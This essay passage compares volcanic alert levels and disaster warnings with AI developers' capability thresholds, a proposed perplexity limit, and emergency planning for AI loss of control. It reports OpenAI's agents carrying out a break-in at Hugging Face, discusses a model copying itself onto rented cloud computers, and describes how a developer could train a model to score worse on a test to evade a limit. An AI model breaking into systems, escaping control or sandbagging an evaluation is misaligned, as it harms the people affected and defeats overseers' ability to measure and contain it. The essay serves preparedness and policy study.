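Each AI company sets its own levels, so each model has one clear authority but AI as a whole has none. In 2025, readers had no common scale for comparing Anthropic's numbered safety levels, OpenAI's "High" and Google's alert threshold. This could cause confusion, as two versions of a single map did around Pinatubo.

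OpenAI may also be running into the problem PHIVOLCS had with Level 5. By mid-November 2026 it had released two more models at the Critical level for cybersecurity. If every new flagship model is Critical and nothing visible happens, people will learn to ignore the word, and OpenAI will have no stronger word for a much more dangerous model. PHIVOLCS took five months to fix this in 1992, by reserving the top level for the eruptions it had meant all along.

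## Alert levels and capability thresholds

The Pinatubo team improvised its five alert levels for a single crisis. Many countries have since set up permanent alert-level schemes, and AI developers have written similar scales into their safety frameworks. Both reduce a complicated expert judgement to a level on a scale, so that people who cannot follow the evidence still know roughly how serious the danger is. Volcanologists have used these scales through hundreds of eruptions and can check how often they chose the right level.

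### Choosing what a level means

Some observatories use the alert level only to describe what the volcano is doing. Fearnley and Beaven give the United States and New Zealand as examples. Scientists there set the level, and other authorities decide how to respond. In Japan and Indonesia, the level comes with instructions.

Japan's volcanic alert scheme dates from 2007 and has five levels. At Level 2 people must keep away from the crater, and at Level 3 they must keep off the mountain. At Level 4 elderly people and others who need more time should leave threatened homes, and at Level 5 everyone in those homes should leave. For each volcano, a council of local officials, volcanologists and staff of the Japan Meteorological Agency (JMA) agrees on the danger areas and evacuation plans in advance. Takagi, who works for the JMA, and Yamasato say in *Volcanic warnings based on appropriate evaluations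 of volcanic activities* that few other countries involve local governments so closely.

Japan ties its volcanic alert levels to actions, so a mayor does not have to work out what "moderate unrest" means for the town. But because raising the level also means closing a mountain or evacuating a village, scientists may hesitate for reasons unrelated to the volcano.

Observatories also have to decide whether an alert level includes a forecast. In 1997 the Alaska Volcano Observatory widened its "Yellow" level to cover a possible eruption in the next few weeks, but in 2007 it adopted definitions with no time limits (Cameron, Prejean and colleagues, 2018, *Alaska Volcano Observatory Alert and Forecasting Timeliness*).

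The United States replaced three volcanic alert scales with one in 2006, partly because emergency managers wanted consistent terms, and New Zealand merged its two in 2014. No worldwide scale exists for hazards on the ground. The World Organisation of Volcano Observatories attributes this to differences in volcanoes, monitoring networks, languages and even the meanings of colours. Mexico gives officials seven levels for the volcano Popocatépetl but shows the public only green, yellow and red.

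Japan uses the same five alert levels everywhere but sets separate criteria for each volcano. Suppose a volcano has erupted three times, and the highest daily earthquake counts before those eruptions were 60, 70 and 30. The Japan Meteorological Agency (JMA) would set the trigger for Level 2 at 30, the lowest of the three, and accept that some days with 30 earthquakes will not be followed by an eruption. About half of the volcanoes in the scheme have never erupted under observation, so JMA borrows criteria from a similar volcano or uses the most abnormal reading so far.

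None of these scales is enough by itself. When an American observatory changes a level, its scientists telephone the main agencies to explain why before they send out the written notice. The US Geological Survey warns in its description of its scale that the terms and colours alone do not give people enough information to decide what to do. The Italian volcanologist Paolo Papale would replace alert levels with probabilities.

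### The colour code for aircraft

On 15 December 1989 a Boeing 747 flew into ash from Redoubt, a volcano in Alaska, and lost power in all four engines. It glided down about 4 km before the crew restarted the engines, roughly 1 km above the mountain peaks. Everyone survived, but repairs to the aircraft cost $80 million.

The head of the Alaska observatory wanted a simple way to tell airlines what Redoubt volcano was doing and suggested four colours at a staff meeting of about 30 people. Specialists in earthquakes, mudflows and ash each wanted their own hazard included, and the scheme grew into a grid of six rows and six columns. After the meeting the observatory went back to the four colours and began using them in February 1990. The International Civil Aviation Organisation, a United Nations agency, later adopted the colour code, which became the world's first standard volcanic scale.

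A single scale suits aviation because pilots cross many countries and mostly need to know about one hazard, ash in the air. People living near a volcano may face lahars, gas or lava, and an eruption that grounds aircraft may not threaten them. American observatories therefore issue a separate alert level for hazards on the ground.

### How often the level was right

Fearnley and Beaven cite a study by Winson and colleagues (2014) as a worldwide test of alert levels. It covered 194 eruptions at 60 volcanoes in 11 countries between 1990 and 2013. For each eruption, the researchers plotted the alert level from 30 days before it began until it ended, then sorted the results into categories. They left out volcanoes with gaps in their records. Italy and Iceland are missing because they did not publish levels or the researchers could not obtain them.

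| Category | What officials did with the level | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed | Did not raise it | 75 | 39% of eruptions |
| Too late | Raised it after the eruption began | 76 | 39% of eruptions |
| Premature | Raised it, then lowered it before the eruption | 5 | 3% of eruptions |
| Almost | Raised it beforehand, but not high enough | 28 | 14% of eruptions |
| Timely | Raised it in steps to a suitably high level beforehand | 10 | 5% of eruptions |
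| Unrest without eruption | Raised it, then lowered it, with no eruption in the next 30 days | About 59 | 33% of alerts |

The study counted both "almost" and "timely" as accurate, for a total of 38 of the 194 eruptions, or 19%. The share was about 30% for eruptions of VEI 3 or more.

The researchers also calculated accuracy as a share of alerts instead of eruptions. This excludes the 75 eruptions that had no alert and includes the 59 alerts without an eruption, for a total of about 178 alerts. If all 59 count as correct, 97 of the 178 were accurate, or 55%. The researchers defend counting them as correct because they checked the reports and found that the volcanoes had been restless. That is fair if an alert level only describes unrest. If people take a raised level as a forecast, the 59 alerts were false alarms and accuracy falls to 21%. Even the 55% may be too high, because nobody could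 count the restless periods for which officials never raised the level.

Officials gave timely alerts for 3% of eruptions of VEI 2 or less and 12% of those of VEI 3. Only six eruptions were larger than VEI 3, too few to compare. Small steam explosions may give no detectable sign, whereas a large body of magma usually has to break rock on its way up, which can be detected. For the same reason, officials gave timely alerts more often at volcanoes that had been sealed for decades than at those with an open vent, where gas and magma can rise quietly.

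Better monitoring also made alerts more accurate, though mostly above a certain level. At volcanoes with one or two seismometers nearby, 14% of eruptions had an accurate alert. At those with three or four, plus instruments for ground movement and gas, 43% did. The four best-equipped volcanoes reached about 50%, but there are too few cases to show whether the extra instruments helped.

The researchers concluded that observatories worry too much about warning early, because only 5 alerts were premature while 151 were missing or late. They recommended raising levels more freely. The 151 strongly support that recommendation, but the 5 are a poor measure of its cost, because the people who pay for an unnecessary closure would also count the 59 alerts that no eruption followed.

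### Later records from Alaska and Japan

Cameron and colleagues counted an eruption as successfully forecast if the Alaska Volcano Observatory issued a formal warning before it began. By that measure, the observatory forecast 9 of 53 eruptions from 1989 to 2017, or 17%, close to the worldwide figure.

Forecasting success varied widely around this average. The observatory forecast all four magmatic eruptions at volcanoes that had a working seismic network and had been quiet for more than 15 years, including Redoubt's in 1989 and 2009. It forecast 3 of 16 at monitored volcanoes that erupt more often, and 2 of 32 at volcanoes without a network. Most of these unmonitored volcanoes are remote, and the observatory's realistic aim there is to detect an eruption quickly enough to warn aircraft.

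Takagi and Yamasato examined 69 periods of volcanic unrest in Japan between December 2007 and March 2025. A warning was followed by an eruption in 14 cases and by no eruption in 45, and in the other 10 an eruption came without a warning. They divided the 14 successes by all 69 cases to get a "threat score" of 0.20, which they called consistent with the earlier worldwide figure of 19%.

The two figures are similar only by coincidence, because the threat score accounts for false alarms and the 19% does not. Japan's officials warned before 14 of 24 eruptions (58%), much better than 19%, but 45 of their 59 warnings (76%) were false alarms. This record looks like the result of a deliberately low threshold, which catches more eruptions but produces more false alarms.

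Japan can sustain this because most of its warnings cause little disruption. By February 2025, JMA had set Level 2 on 95 occasions and Level 3 on 37, but Levels 4 and 5, which affect people's homes, only twice each.

### Ontake, 27 September 2014

Ontake, a volcano in central Japan that is popular with hikers, erupted at 11:52 on a Saturday in the autumn walking season. The steam explosion threw rocks over the summit. The alert was at Level 1, which JMA then labelled "Normal". According to the Cabinet Office of Japan's *Looking Back on the Mount Ontake Eruption*, the agency raised it to Level 3 at 12:36, 44 minutes after the eruption began. The eruption killed 58 people, and five more are still missing.

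JMA had a written criterion that might have prevented this. Under it, 50 or more volcanic earthquakes in a day were a reason to move to Level 2, which would have kept people away from the crater. Instruments recorded 52 on 10 September and 85 on the 11th, more than two weeks before the eruption. But the criteria were marked as a guide, to be considered with other data, and officials decided to stay at Level 1.

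The judgment published by the Courts of Japan sets out their reasons. Before Ontake's previous eruption, in 2007, there had been 164 earthquakes in one day. In 1988 and 1992 the daily count had passed 50 without an eruption. Volcanic tremor, a continuous shaking that had come well before the eruptions of 1991 and 2007, did not appear this time until the day of the eruption. There were only five low-frequency earthquakes, which can mean that fluid is moving underground.

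On 17 September the officials emailed several professors to say that they did not plan to raise the alert level unless something changed. Nobody objected, though one professor later testified to feeling uneasy but not knowing enough to argue. On 25 September a participant in a weekly review meeting pointed out that satellite measurements might show the mountain swelling by less than a centimetre. The group decided that the change was too small to distinguish from noise. Two of the prefecture's seismometers, one of them at the summit, were broken at the time.

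Hikers injured in the Mt. Ontake eruption and the families of the dead sued the state and the prefecture. A lower court ruled in 2022 that JMA officials had breached their duty of care but did not find that the breach had caused the deaths and injuries, so it awarded no damages. The Tokyo High Court dismissed the appeal on 21 October 2024 and found no breach. Jiji Press' *Tokyo High Court Rejects Claim over Mt. Ontake Deaths* reports that the 32 plaintiffs had asked for 376 million yen. The families also lost in the Supreme Court in January 2026, according to Kyodo News' *御嶽山で火山防災の強化へ誓い 戦後最悪の噴火、慰霊の献花* (2026).

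According to Japan's Ministry of Justice, the High Court held that keeping the level at 1 would have been unlawful only if it was markedly unreasonable given what volcanologists knew at the time. The court also decided that being unable to rule out swelling was not enough for a warning, because the law defines a warning as a forecast based on scientific observation.

A decision can pass that test and still be poor. The court discussed three earlier episodes with more than 50 earthquakes in a day, one of which led to an eruption within about three months. Woo calculated that closing Ontake's crater would break even at about a 2.3% chance of eruption over three months. Three episodes are far too few to establish a probability, but the real figure would have to be very far below one in three for Level 1 to be the better choice.

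### What Japan changed afterwards

JMA deleted the note that had left room for discretion, so any one of the listed signs at Ontake now means Level 2. It reviewed its criteria for every volcano and began publishing them in 2016. It also stopped calling Level 1 "Normal" and replaced it with a reminder that the volcano is active. Hikers may well have read "Normal" as "safe", but it meant only that nobody had seen enough to justify a warning.

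Fixed criteria cannot trigger a warning for an eruption with no recognised signs. In January 2018 Mount Motoshirane, which people had considered stable, erupted near a ski resort while its alert was at Level 1. According to a commentary in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, 12 people were killed or injured, and Japan had regrettably not used the lessons of Ontake.

Criteria can also fail at a well-studied volcano. Asama has had an observatory since 1911, but two small eruptions in August 2019 came without the usual earthquakes and gas. Takagi and Yamasato reviewed the records and found that one type of shallow earthquake had almost stopped while another had become more frequent. They think a partial blockage in the volcano's conduit let pressure build up. They wrote a rule to detect this, and JMA adopted it in 2024.

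The new rule would have raised the alert 75 hours before the first of those eruptions. It would not have triggered again in time for the second, 18 days later, but the alert would still have been up because the rule also requires officials to wait about a month before lowering it. This is encouraging but not a real test, because the researchers chose the thresholds by trial and error on the same two eruptions.

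Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2026) asked how many false alarms would be worth accepting. In *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, they ran a machine-learning forecast on old earthquake recordings and added up the costs of acting on it. At Ontake in 2013 and 2014, the forecast would have raised 40 false alarms and still cut losses by about 90%. This result depends on a single eruption, and it assumes that officials would have closed the summit in time and that hikers would have obeyed after dozens of false alarms. It does at least show that many false alarms can be worth accepting when each one closes a footpath and a missed eruption kills dozens of people.

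### How the AI thresholds work

AI safety frameworks resemble the Japanese scheme more than the American one because each threshold comes with an action. Unlike in the Japanese scheme, the instructions are for the developer instead of the public.

| Developer and threshold | What the model could do | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, AI Safety Level 3 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons | Block dangerous requests and protect the model against theft |
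| OpenAI, High | Make an existing route to severe harm easier | Have adequate safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, Critical | Open up a new route to severe harm | Have adequate safeguards during development too |
| Google DeepMind, alert threshold | Come close to a critical capability level | Prepare a response and test further |
| Google DeepMind, critical capability level | Cause severe harm if nobody adds safeguards | Strengthen security and review the safeguards before release |

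Anthropic named its levels after the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It rates each model separately for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and the ability to improve AI. Google DeepMind sets critical levels for similar dangers and puts each alert threshold below the critical level so that staff have time to respond.

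Developers rate each danger separately because a model that is excellent at finding software flaws may be little help to someone growing a virus. Volcanologists separate ash from lahars for the same reason. Separate ratings make the message more complicated.

A volcanic criterion can also draw on earlier eruptions, as the trigger of 30 earthquakes a day does, but the AI thresholds have no such history. Developers chose them by imagining how a disaster could happen and working out what AI capability it would require. That is reasonable, and JMA has to do something similar for volcanoes that have never erupted under observation, but nobody can yet say how often thresholds chosen this way would be too high or too low.

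### Acting before the threshold was certain

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its Level 3 safeguards, although it had not confirmed that the model had reached the threshold. One reason was a trial in which people without specialist training had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, compared with 63% for those who also had the model. This roughly 2.5-fold increase was close enough to the level that worried Anthropic that it could not rule out the danger, though it had done so for every earlier model. It did rule out the need for Level 4 safeguards.

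One set of safeguards used separate AI systems to check requests and answers in real time and block those that could help someone make such a weapon. The other was more than 100 security measures to protect the model's weights, such as requiring two people to approve access. A week earlier, Anthropic had made its security standard easier to meet by no longer requiring protection against its most sophisticated insiders.

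Anthropic acted without having established that its criterion was met, whereas JMA's officials at Ontake looked for further evidence before acting even though a written criterion had been met. If Anthropic had followed the High Court's view that a possibility does not justify a warning merely because it can't be ruled out, it would have left Claude Opus 4 at the lower level.

Cost probably explains part of the difference. The safeguards were expensive, but Anthropic could still sell the model, and most users would never notice the filters. Closing Ontake's summit would have cost little, but the officials treated the decision as a scientific question about whether an eruption was likely. The court agreed that the number of hikers should not normally affect the alert level.

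### When a level becomes expensive

Volcanologists consider the consequences when they set alert levels, whatever the formal rules. Fearnley and Beaven cite research showing that American scientists consult locally and weigh social and political factors, even though the American scale is supposed to describe only the volcano. In Indonesia in 2013, according to the worldwide study of alert levels, Sinabung was sending ash 7 to 10 km high, but scientists did not raise the alert to the highest level because few people on the ground were in danger. They waited until the lava dome seemed likely to collapse, when an evacuation would be in proportion to the risk.

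That was a sensible decision about evacuation, but it made the level a poor description of the volcano. Pilots and others who needed to know about the ash had to look elsewhere. When one level both describes the danger and triggers the response, officials will tend to keep it low if the response is costly.

AI developers face the same pressure, and they can also rewrite the scale. Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, committed it to pausing training of more powerful models if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Version 3, from February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones continued. It also said that tests often give ambiguous results and that it could not reach the strictest security levels alone.

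*TIME*'s *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) reported that Anthropic would still delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy also separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks all developers should do, and commits it to publishing regular reports on the risks of its models.

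The argument about competitors has some force because one company can remove only part of the danger, and the cost-loss calculation for holding back a model includes only that part as a benefit. But the condition is hard to apply. A developer that is slightly behind has no obligation to delay, and the leader can always doubt that it is ahead. If several companies adopted the same rule, all could continue despite a danger that each recognised.

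OpenAI has changed its framework in a similar direction. The 2023 version had four levels and barred the company from developing a model further if it was still Critical after safeguards. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped the two lowest levels and stopped tracking the risk that a model could be dangerously persuasive. It also allowed itself to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind has mostly added to its framework, including a threshold in September 2025 for models that could manipulate people on a large scale.

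Volcano observatories also revise their alert schemes. PHIVOLCS changed its levels in 1992 because people had misunderstood them, and JMA removed its officials' discretion after 63 people died or went missing. In both cases, experience had exposed a fault in the scheme. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment before ever using it, so nobody learned whether the threshold was in the right place. The company had changed its view of how much a pause would cost and how little pausing alone would achieve.

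Separating the finding from the response would reduce this pressure. A developer could publish which abilities a model has, using fixed definitions, and announce separately what it will do. It might still carry on, but it would have no reason to describe the model as less dangerous to do so. OpenAI came fairly close to this when it released Astra without lowering the Critical rating. Japan's record suggests another remedy: attaching actions that cause little disruption to the lower levels, so that people get used to raising the alert level.

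### One number for every developer

Companies could also agree to stop together, which would remove the objection to stopping alone. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Under the plan, described in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would move over time. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick.

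To calculate perplexity, testers give the model a passage and record the probability it assigns to each word that actually came next. Suppose the passage has four words, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of that, a kind of average, is 1/4. Perplexity is the inverse, 4. The model was as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity, and a perfect one would score 1.

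The measure is attractive because developers already use it to track training, it changes smoothly, and it does not depend on testers finding the right way to bring out a dangerous ability. Testers could also use it to compare models from different companies, but they would need the same unseen text and a common unit, since companies split text into pieces differently.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on the idea, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought a perplexity limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying tasks and receiving rewards. This training can make a model much better at breaking into computers without improving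 its prediction of ordinary text, so a company close to the limit could keep increasing its model's abilities while its score stayed the same. The company could also train the model to do slightly worse on the kind of text in the test.

Perplexity resembles the Volcanic Explosivity Index (VEI), which Ruiz showed is a poor guide to how deadly an eruption will be. People near a volcano need to know which valley the lahar will follow. Similarly, people defending a hospital's computers need to know whether a model can break into them, which perplexity doesn't measure. The aviation colour code works as a world standard partly because it covers one hazard for one group of users, whereas a limit on perplexity would have to cover every danger from AI.

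Perplexity would be more useful as an early trigger than as a measure of danger. Developers could agree that any model whose perplexity falls below a set figure must go through a full set of tests for specific abilities before they train it further. JMA's criteria now work similarly, requiring officials to act on a count of earthquakes without first determining their cause. Some models would go through the tests unnecessarily, and developers would need a second trigger for models that gain their abilities through reinforcement learning. A company that manipulates its perplexity figure would escape the extra tests, but it would still have to rate its model against its own thresholds.

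## Why a correct warning can fail to move people

An alert level protects people only if they act on it. In October 1985, Colombian geologists published a map showing mudflows from the volcano Nevado del Ruiz covering the whole town of Armero. Five weeks later, on the night of 13 November, the volcano erupted and a mudflow killed about 22,000 people there. The mudflow took roughly two hours to reach the town, and many residents could have walked to high ground in less than half an hour.

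### A year of unrest

Climbers on Ruiz began to feel earthquakes and see plumes of gas in December 1984. Few Colombians thought the volcano was dangerous, since its last major eruption had been in 1595. A mudflow in 1845 had killed 1,000 people and crossed the ground where Armero later stood, but nobody alive remembered it. *Preeruption Awareness and Preparedness*, a chapter of the US National Research Council's report on the disaster, describes a 1985 Civil Defence booklet with public instructions for a dozen or so hazards, but not for volcanoes.

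In March 1985 the United Nations sent John Tomblin, who had estimated the odds on Guadeloupe nine years earlier. He recommended seismographs, a map of the danger areas, and a plan for warning and evacuating the people in them. INGEOMINAS, the national geology and mining institute, installed the first four seismographs in July. The map was not finished until October, which left local officials five weeks to plan with it before the eruption.

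By August the instruments were recording 5 to 20 earthquakes a day. INGEOMINAS pointed out that, worldwide, such earthquakes had come with large eruptions about a quarter of the time. On 11 September a small explosion of steam, ash and rock injured no one, but it got the government's attention. Civil Defence wrote an emergency plan that month, then in October added radios and counted the people living along five rivers.

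### The map of 7 October

The report that came with the map said that nobody could predict when Ruiz would erupt, but that catastrophic lahars were certain if it did. The Pinatubo team sent officials much the same message in 1991.

Members of Congress and local officials found the danger hard to accept, and some feared that people would panic if they heard about it. Congress criticised INGEOMINAS and Civil Defence for alarming the public. The National Research Council's team later looked for signs that the campaign had frightened anyone and found none.

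The fear of panic still affected what people heard. Civil Defence sent volunteers into the towns partly to build confidence, and the volunteers knew little about volcanic mudflows. The leaflet for Armero's region correctly told people to leave the riverbanks and stay high in the hills if a mudflow came. But it listed mudflows alongside ash, gas and burning rock, and gave little idea of how big one could be or how residents would learn that it was coming. A few people did move away from the rivers in October, some after noticing that the water was unusually dirty.

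The national government was unwilling to accept the economic or political damage of an early evacuation or a false alarm. Nobody could say when the volcano would erupt, so waiting for a better forecast meant accepting some chance of losing the town. The cost-loss rule suggests that this was the wrong choice. A lahar would kill most of Armero's residents, so a three-month evacuation would have been worthwhile once the chance of a lahar in that period reached 1 to 2%. If the one-in-four chance of a large eruption had been spread evenly over two years, it would have come to about 3% for any three months. These figures are rough, and 3% is not far above the threshold, but the case for much cheaper precautions, such as rehearsing a walk uphill, was overwhelming.

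### Eight hours on 13 November

The National Research Council's *The Warning Period* (1991) reconstructs the day from interviews and written accounts, which do not agree on every detail. Many of the people who knew what happened in Armero died there.

| Time | In the region | In Armero |
|---|---|---|
| 3 p.m. | A steam explosion sends up black ash. Within about an hour the regional Civil Defence director, in the city of Ibagué, hears of it, and INGEOMINAS's regional director advises preparing to evacuate | No warning yet |
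| 5 p.m. | The regional emergency committee meets and names Armero among the towns that should prepare | Ash begins to fall |
| 6 p.m. | The committee is still meeting | A priest reassures people at mass; radio announcers tell them to stay calm and indoors |
| 7 p.m. | The meeting ends, and some members ask the Red Cross to prepare three towns for evacuation | A storm begins and the electricity fails on and off |
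| 7.30 p.m. | The Red Cross in Ibagué reportedly orders an evacuation by radio | No sign of an organised effort to warn residents |
| Just after 9 p.m. | The main eruption melts ice on the summit | Thunder may be hiding the noise |
| 9.45 p.m. | Civil Defence officials in the town of Murillo report the eruption to Ibagué, and the director there radios Armero | Nobody answers |
| 10.30 p.m. | Several towns radio that an "avalanche" is coming | A Civil Defence official hears advice to leave |
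| After 11 p.m. | | The lahar arrives |

The scientists' message reached the regional committee quickly. By about 7.30 p.m. the Red Cross, Civil Defence and the police in Armero probably knew that the committee was worried, though the council's team could not confirm every alert. The message went no further because nobody had settled how these officials should warn the public or what they should tell people to do. The committee had scheduled a meeting about the emergency plans for 15 November, two days after the eruption.

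During the meeting, the Red Cross also told committee members that the abnormal conditions in the north of the region had ended. The ash had apparently stopped falling, and people in Armero could reasonably have thought the eruption was over.

The mayor of Armero was reportedly on his amateur radio when the lahar arrived, saying he did not think there was much danger. Officials told the council's team that he had imagined mud would move slowly and leave plenty of time to act. Others expected more ash, or a flood like a recent one that had done only minor damage.

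Some families escaped because they left at once when friends or relatives telephoned. The calls probably came from Líbano, a town about 19 km upstream where people could hear the lahar passing. The families trusted the callers, who were describing something happening at that moment.

### Which failure mattered most

The forecast was imprecise. Geologists who collected gas at the summit on 12 November saw no clear sign of an imminent explosion. A better forecast would have helped, but it was no longer needed after nine o'clock the next evening, because people on the mountain could see the eruption and the rising rivers. They had up to an hour and three-quarters to get a message to the town.

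The local authorities were not ready for the warning. They had a map, leaflets and radios, but no tested way to wake a town at night during a power cut. The reassuring advice to stay indoors made matters worse, because it suits falling ash but is deadly when a lahar is coming.

Nobody had also agreed in advance on what observation would trigger an evacuation, so each official had to judge the danger again from partial information. If the rule had been that everyone goes to high ground whenever Ruiz throws out ash, the town would have spent a night on the hills for nothing after the 11 September explosion, and perhaps another night or two after smaller ashfalls. It would also have been on the hills on 13 November. A trigger like this can protect people even when the forecast is poor, as long as they accept some false alarms.

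The council's team doubted that an earlier order, issued before anyone had seen the mudflows, would have persuaded people to leave home in the dark and rain for a vague reason. That is a fair defence of the committee's members, who did not know that they had only hours. But if residents had learned over the previous months what a lahar could do to Armero, the news that Ruiz had erupted would have been reason enough to leave.

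### Showing people what a lahar does

After the disaster, volcanologists asked why people who could have walked to safety had stayed. They concluded that many residents had not understood that *flujo de lodo*, "flow of mud", meant a huge wall of mud, sand, boulders and trees. Maurice Krafft, a French volcanologist who filmed eruptions, worked with colleagues on a video for the international association of volcanologists. The video showed how far and fast each hazard travels and what it does when it reaches houses and people. The committee overseeing it argued about whether to show dead bodies, and decided to do so to shock audiences into paying attention.

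Maurice Krafft's film on volcanic hazards was still a rough cut when Pinatubo became restless in 1991. Scientists showed it to governors, mayors, village leaders and journalists, put it on television and gave away copies. They reported that many people who had not grasped the threat changed their minds soon after seeing it. A short clip of a girl trapped in the Armero mud drew gasps at every briefing. On their way to Pinatubo, Krafft and his wife Katia stopped at Unzen, a volcano in Japan, to get better footage of pyroclastic flows. One of the flows killed them, and their deaths made the film more powerful.

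This account comes from the people who showed the film, who had reason to believe in it, and nobody compared towns that saw it with towns that did not. The volcano was also becoming more alarming by the week. But officials took the threat more seriously soon after the screenings, some of them before the large explosions, so the film was probably a major reason. The mayor of Angeles City was the exception, and his briefing met with indifference or hostility.

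The phrase "loss of control" may fail in AI warnings the way "flow of mud" failed in volcanic ones. A hospital manager who hears it could easily picture a chatbot giving strange answers. No film of an AI catastrophe exists, and an invented one would be easier to dismiss and might lead people to prepare for the wrong disaster. For cyberattacks, a developer could do better by running its model against a copy of the hospital's network while the manager watches. The nearest thing to footage of loss of control is the record of the more than 17,000 actions that OpenAI's agents took during the Hugging Face break-in. A step-by-step account of the break-in would give officials a concrete, small-scale example to picture.

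### Who would receive an AI warning

Most of the people who could act on an AI warning are not members of the public. The table lists actions each group could take if a developer reported that a dangerous model had escaped its control.

| Recipient | Within hours | Within weeks |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Shut down the copies it runs and cancel their passwords | Find out how the model got out and fix the weakness |
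| Cloud companies, which rent out computers | Cut off the machines the model is using | Check who has rented large amounts of computing power |
| Hospitals and power companies | Disconnect important systems from the internet | Repair software and practise working offline |
| Governments | Order a shutdown, if the law allows, and alert other governments | Pass the necessary laws and run exercises |
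| The public | Very little | Keep backups and some supplies |

People can take several of these steps within hours only if someone has spent weeks preparing them. A hospital that has never practised working without its network can't safely disconnect it on request, just as Armero couldn't improvise an evacuation at nine in the evening.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, found gaps at most of these points. Governments and developers had no shared definition of loss of control and did not agree on its best warning signs. Developers' safety frameworks set no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. The study recommended escalation procedures with regular drills, and legal protection for employees who report problems. It also warned that containment may fail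 if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

The lack of a trigger is the failure most like Armero's. An engineer who sees a model behaving strangely at midnight would have to decide alone whether it was serious enough to wake a government official. If the engineer expects to look foolish, it is easier to wait until morning.

### Whether a plan exists

Researchers have described this gap for several years. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) examined how the US government could detect and respond to AI threats, including loss of control, using lessons from counter-terrorism and pandemic planning. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) still listed a suitable emergency plan for AI projects and governments among their open research questions. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards human extinction as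 the likely result of current AI development. They want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical and legal capacity to halt dangerous AI work on demand. In May 2026, Gruetzemacher found that very little work dealt with what to do once an AI system is operating outside human control, and proposed a framework for containing it and limiting the damage.

In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe a RAND exercise they ran four times, in which participants played the US president's most senior security advisers and had to recommend a response to an AI crisis. Such exercises can reveal gaps, but they reach only a few people at the top, and in Colombia the top of the chain worked fairly well on 13 November.

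Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, suggest a useful test: if an unreleased model copied itself onto rented cloud computers today, who would detect it, which agency would be in charge, and what legal powers would that agency need to stop the model? A government can answer these questions without knowing how likely the event is, much as the geologists at Ruiz could describe what an eruption would do without predicting when it would happen.

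The researchers then rated how well governments could respond to four kinds of scenario: loss of control, concentration of power, and the use of AI in biological attacks and cyberattacks. Existing institutions seemed partly able to handle the biological and cyber scenarios, but much less able to handle the other two. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed up to 12 of the 13 abilities rated, with no substitute for any. The numbers are weak evidence, because this was a small pilot that covered 13 of 65 abilities and the researchers did the scoring themselves. The stronger point is that a response is less likely to work the more abilities it depends on. If it needs 12 and each has an independent 90% chance of working, the whole response has only a 28% chance.

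A government might never start planning for a catastrophe that its risk assessment leaves out. The British government's security risk assessment excludes emerging risks that are more than two years away or less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, or about 1 in 20,000 a year. That is above the probability cutoff, but nearly all of the risk is more than two years away.

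A related problem is that companies and agencies don't know what the others would do in a crisis. Earlier in 2026, Mengesha proposed addressing this with a public registry of plans. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan for a set of imagined crises, stating what they would do, what would trigger it and what resources they would use. An official body would compare the plans and look for gaps. Companies that failed to act when their own trigger was met could forfeit a bond. Mengesha expects resistance, because firms value the freedom to decide later and a badly chosen trigger could produce false alarms. Still, a registry would probably have caught the problem at Armero, where the regional committee's plan relied on local officials who had no plan of their own.

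### China's emergency system

China has added AI to its system for handling other disasters. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that the national emergency plan of February 2025 listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Chinese emergency law divides disaster management into four phases: preparing, watching for warning signs, responding, and rebuilding. Guidelines issued in September 2025 apply these phases to AI services, with ten categories of incident and four levels of severity.

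This gives officials an existing chain of command. But according to Zhang and colleagues, China's AI rules mostly cover harmful content and ordinary security failures, and preparation for catastrophes is underdeveloped. They want regulators to require tests for catastrophic abilities and to make developers commit in advance to safeguards at each threshold. A formal system also doesn't guarantee readiness. Colombia had a national plan, a regional committee and a map by October 1985, but the chain of command still failed in the town.

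### When an incident should trigger an alert

Some laws now set deadlines for reporting AI incidents. Zhang and colleagues list 24 hours in California for an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and 72 hours in New York for safety incidents. The European Union's voluntary code for developers allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. All of these are longer than the time Armero had, which was less than two hours. A deadline also doesn't help until the developer knows what has happened, and after the Hugging Face break-in OpenAI took several days to realise that its own agents were responsible.

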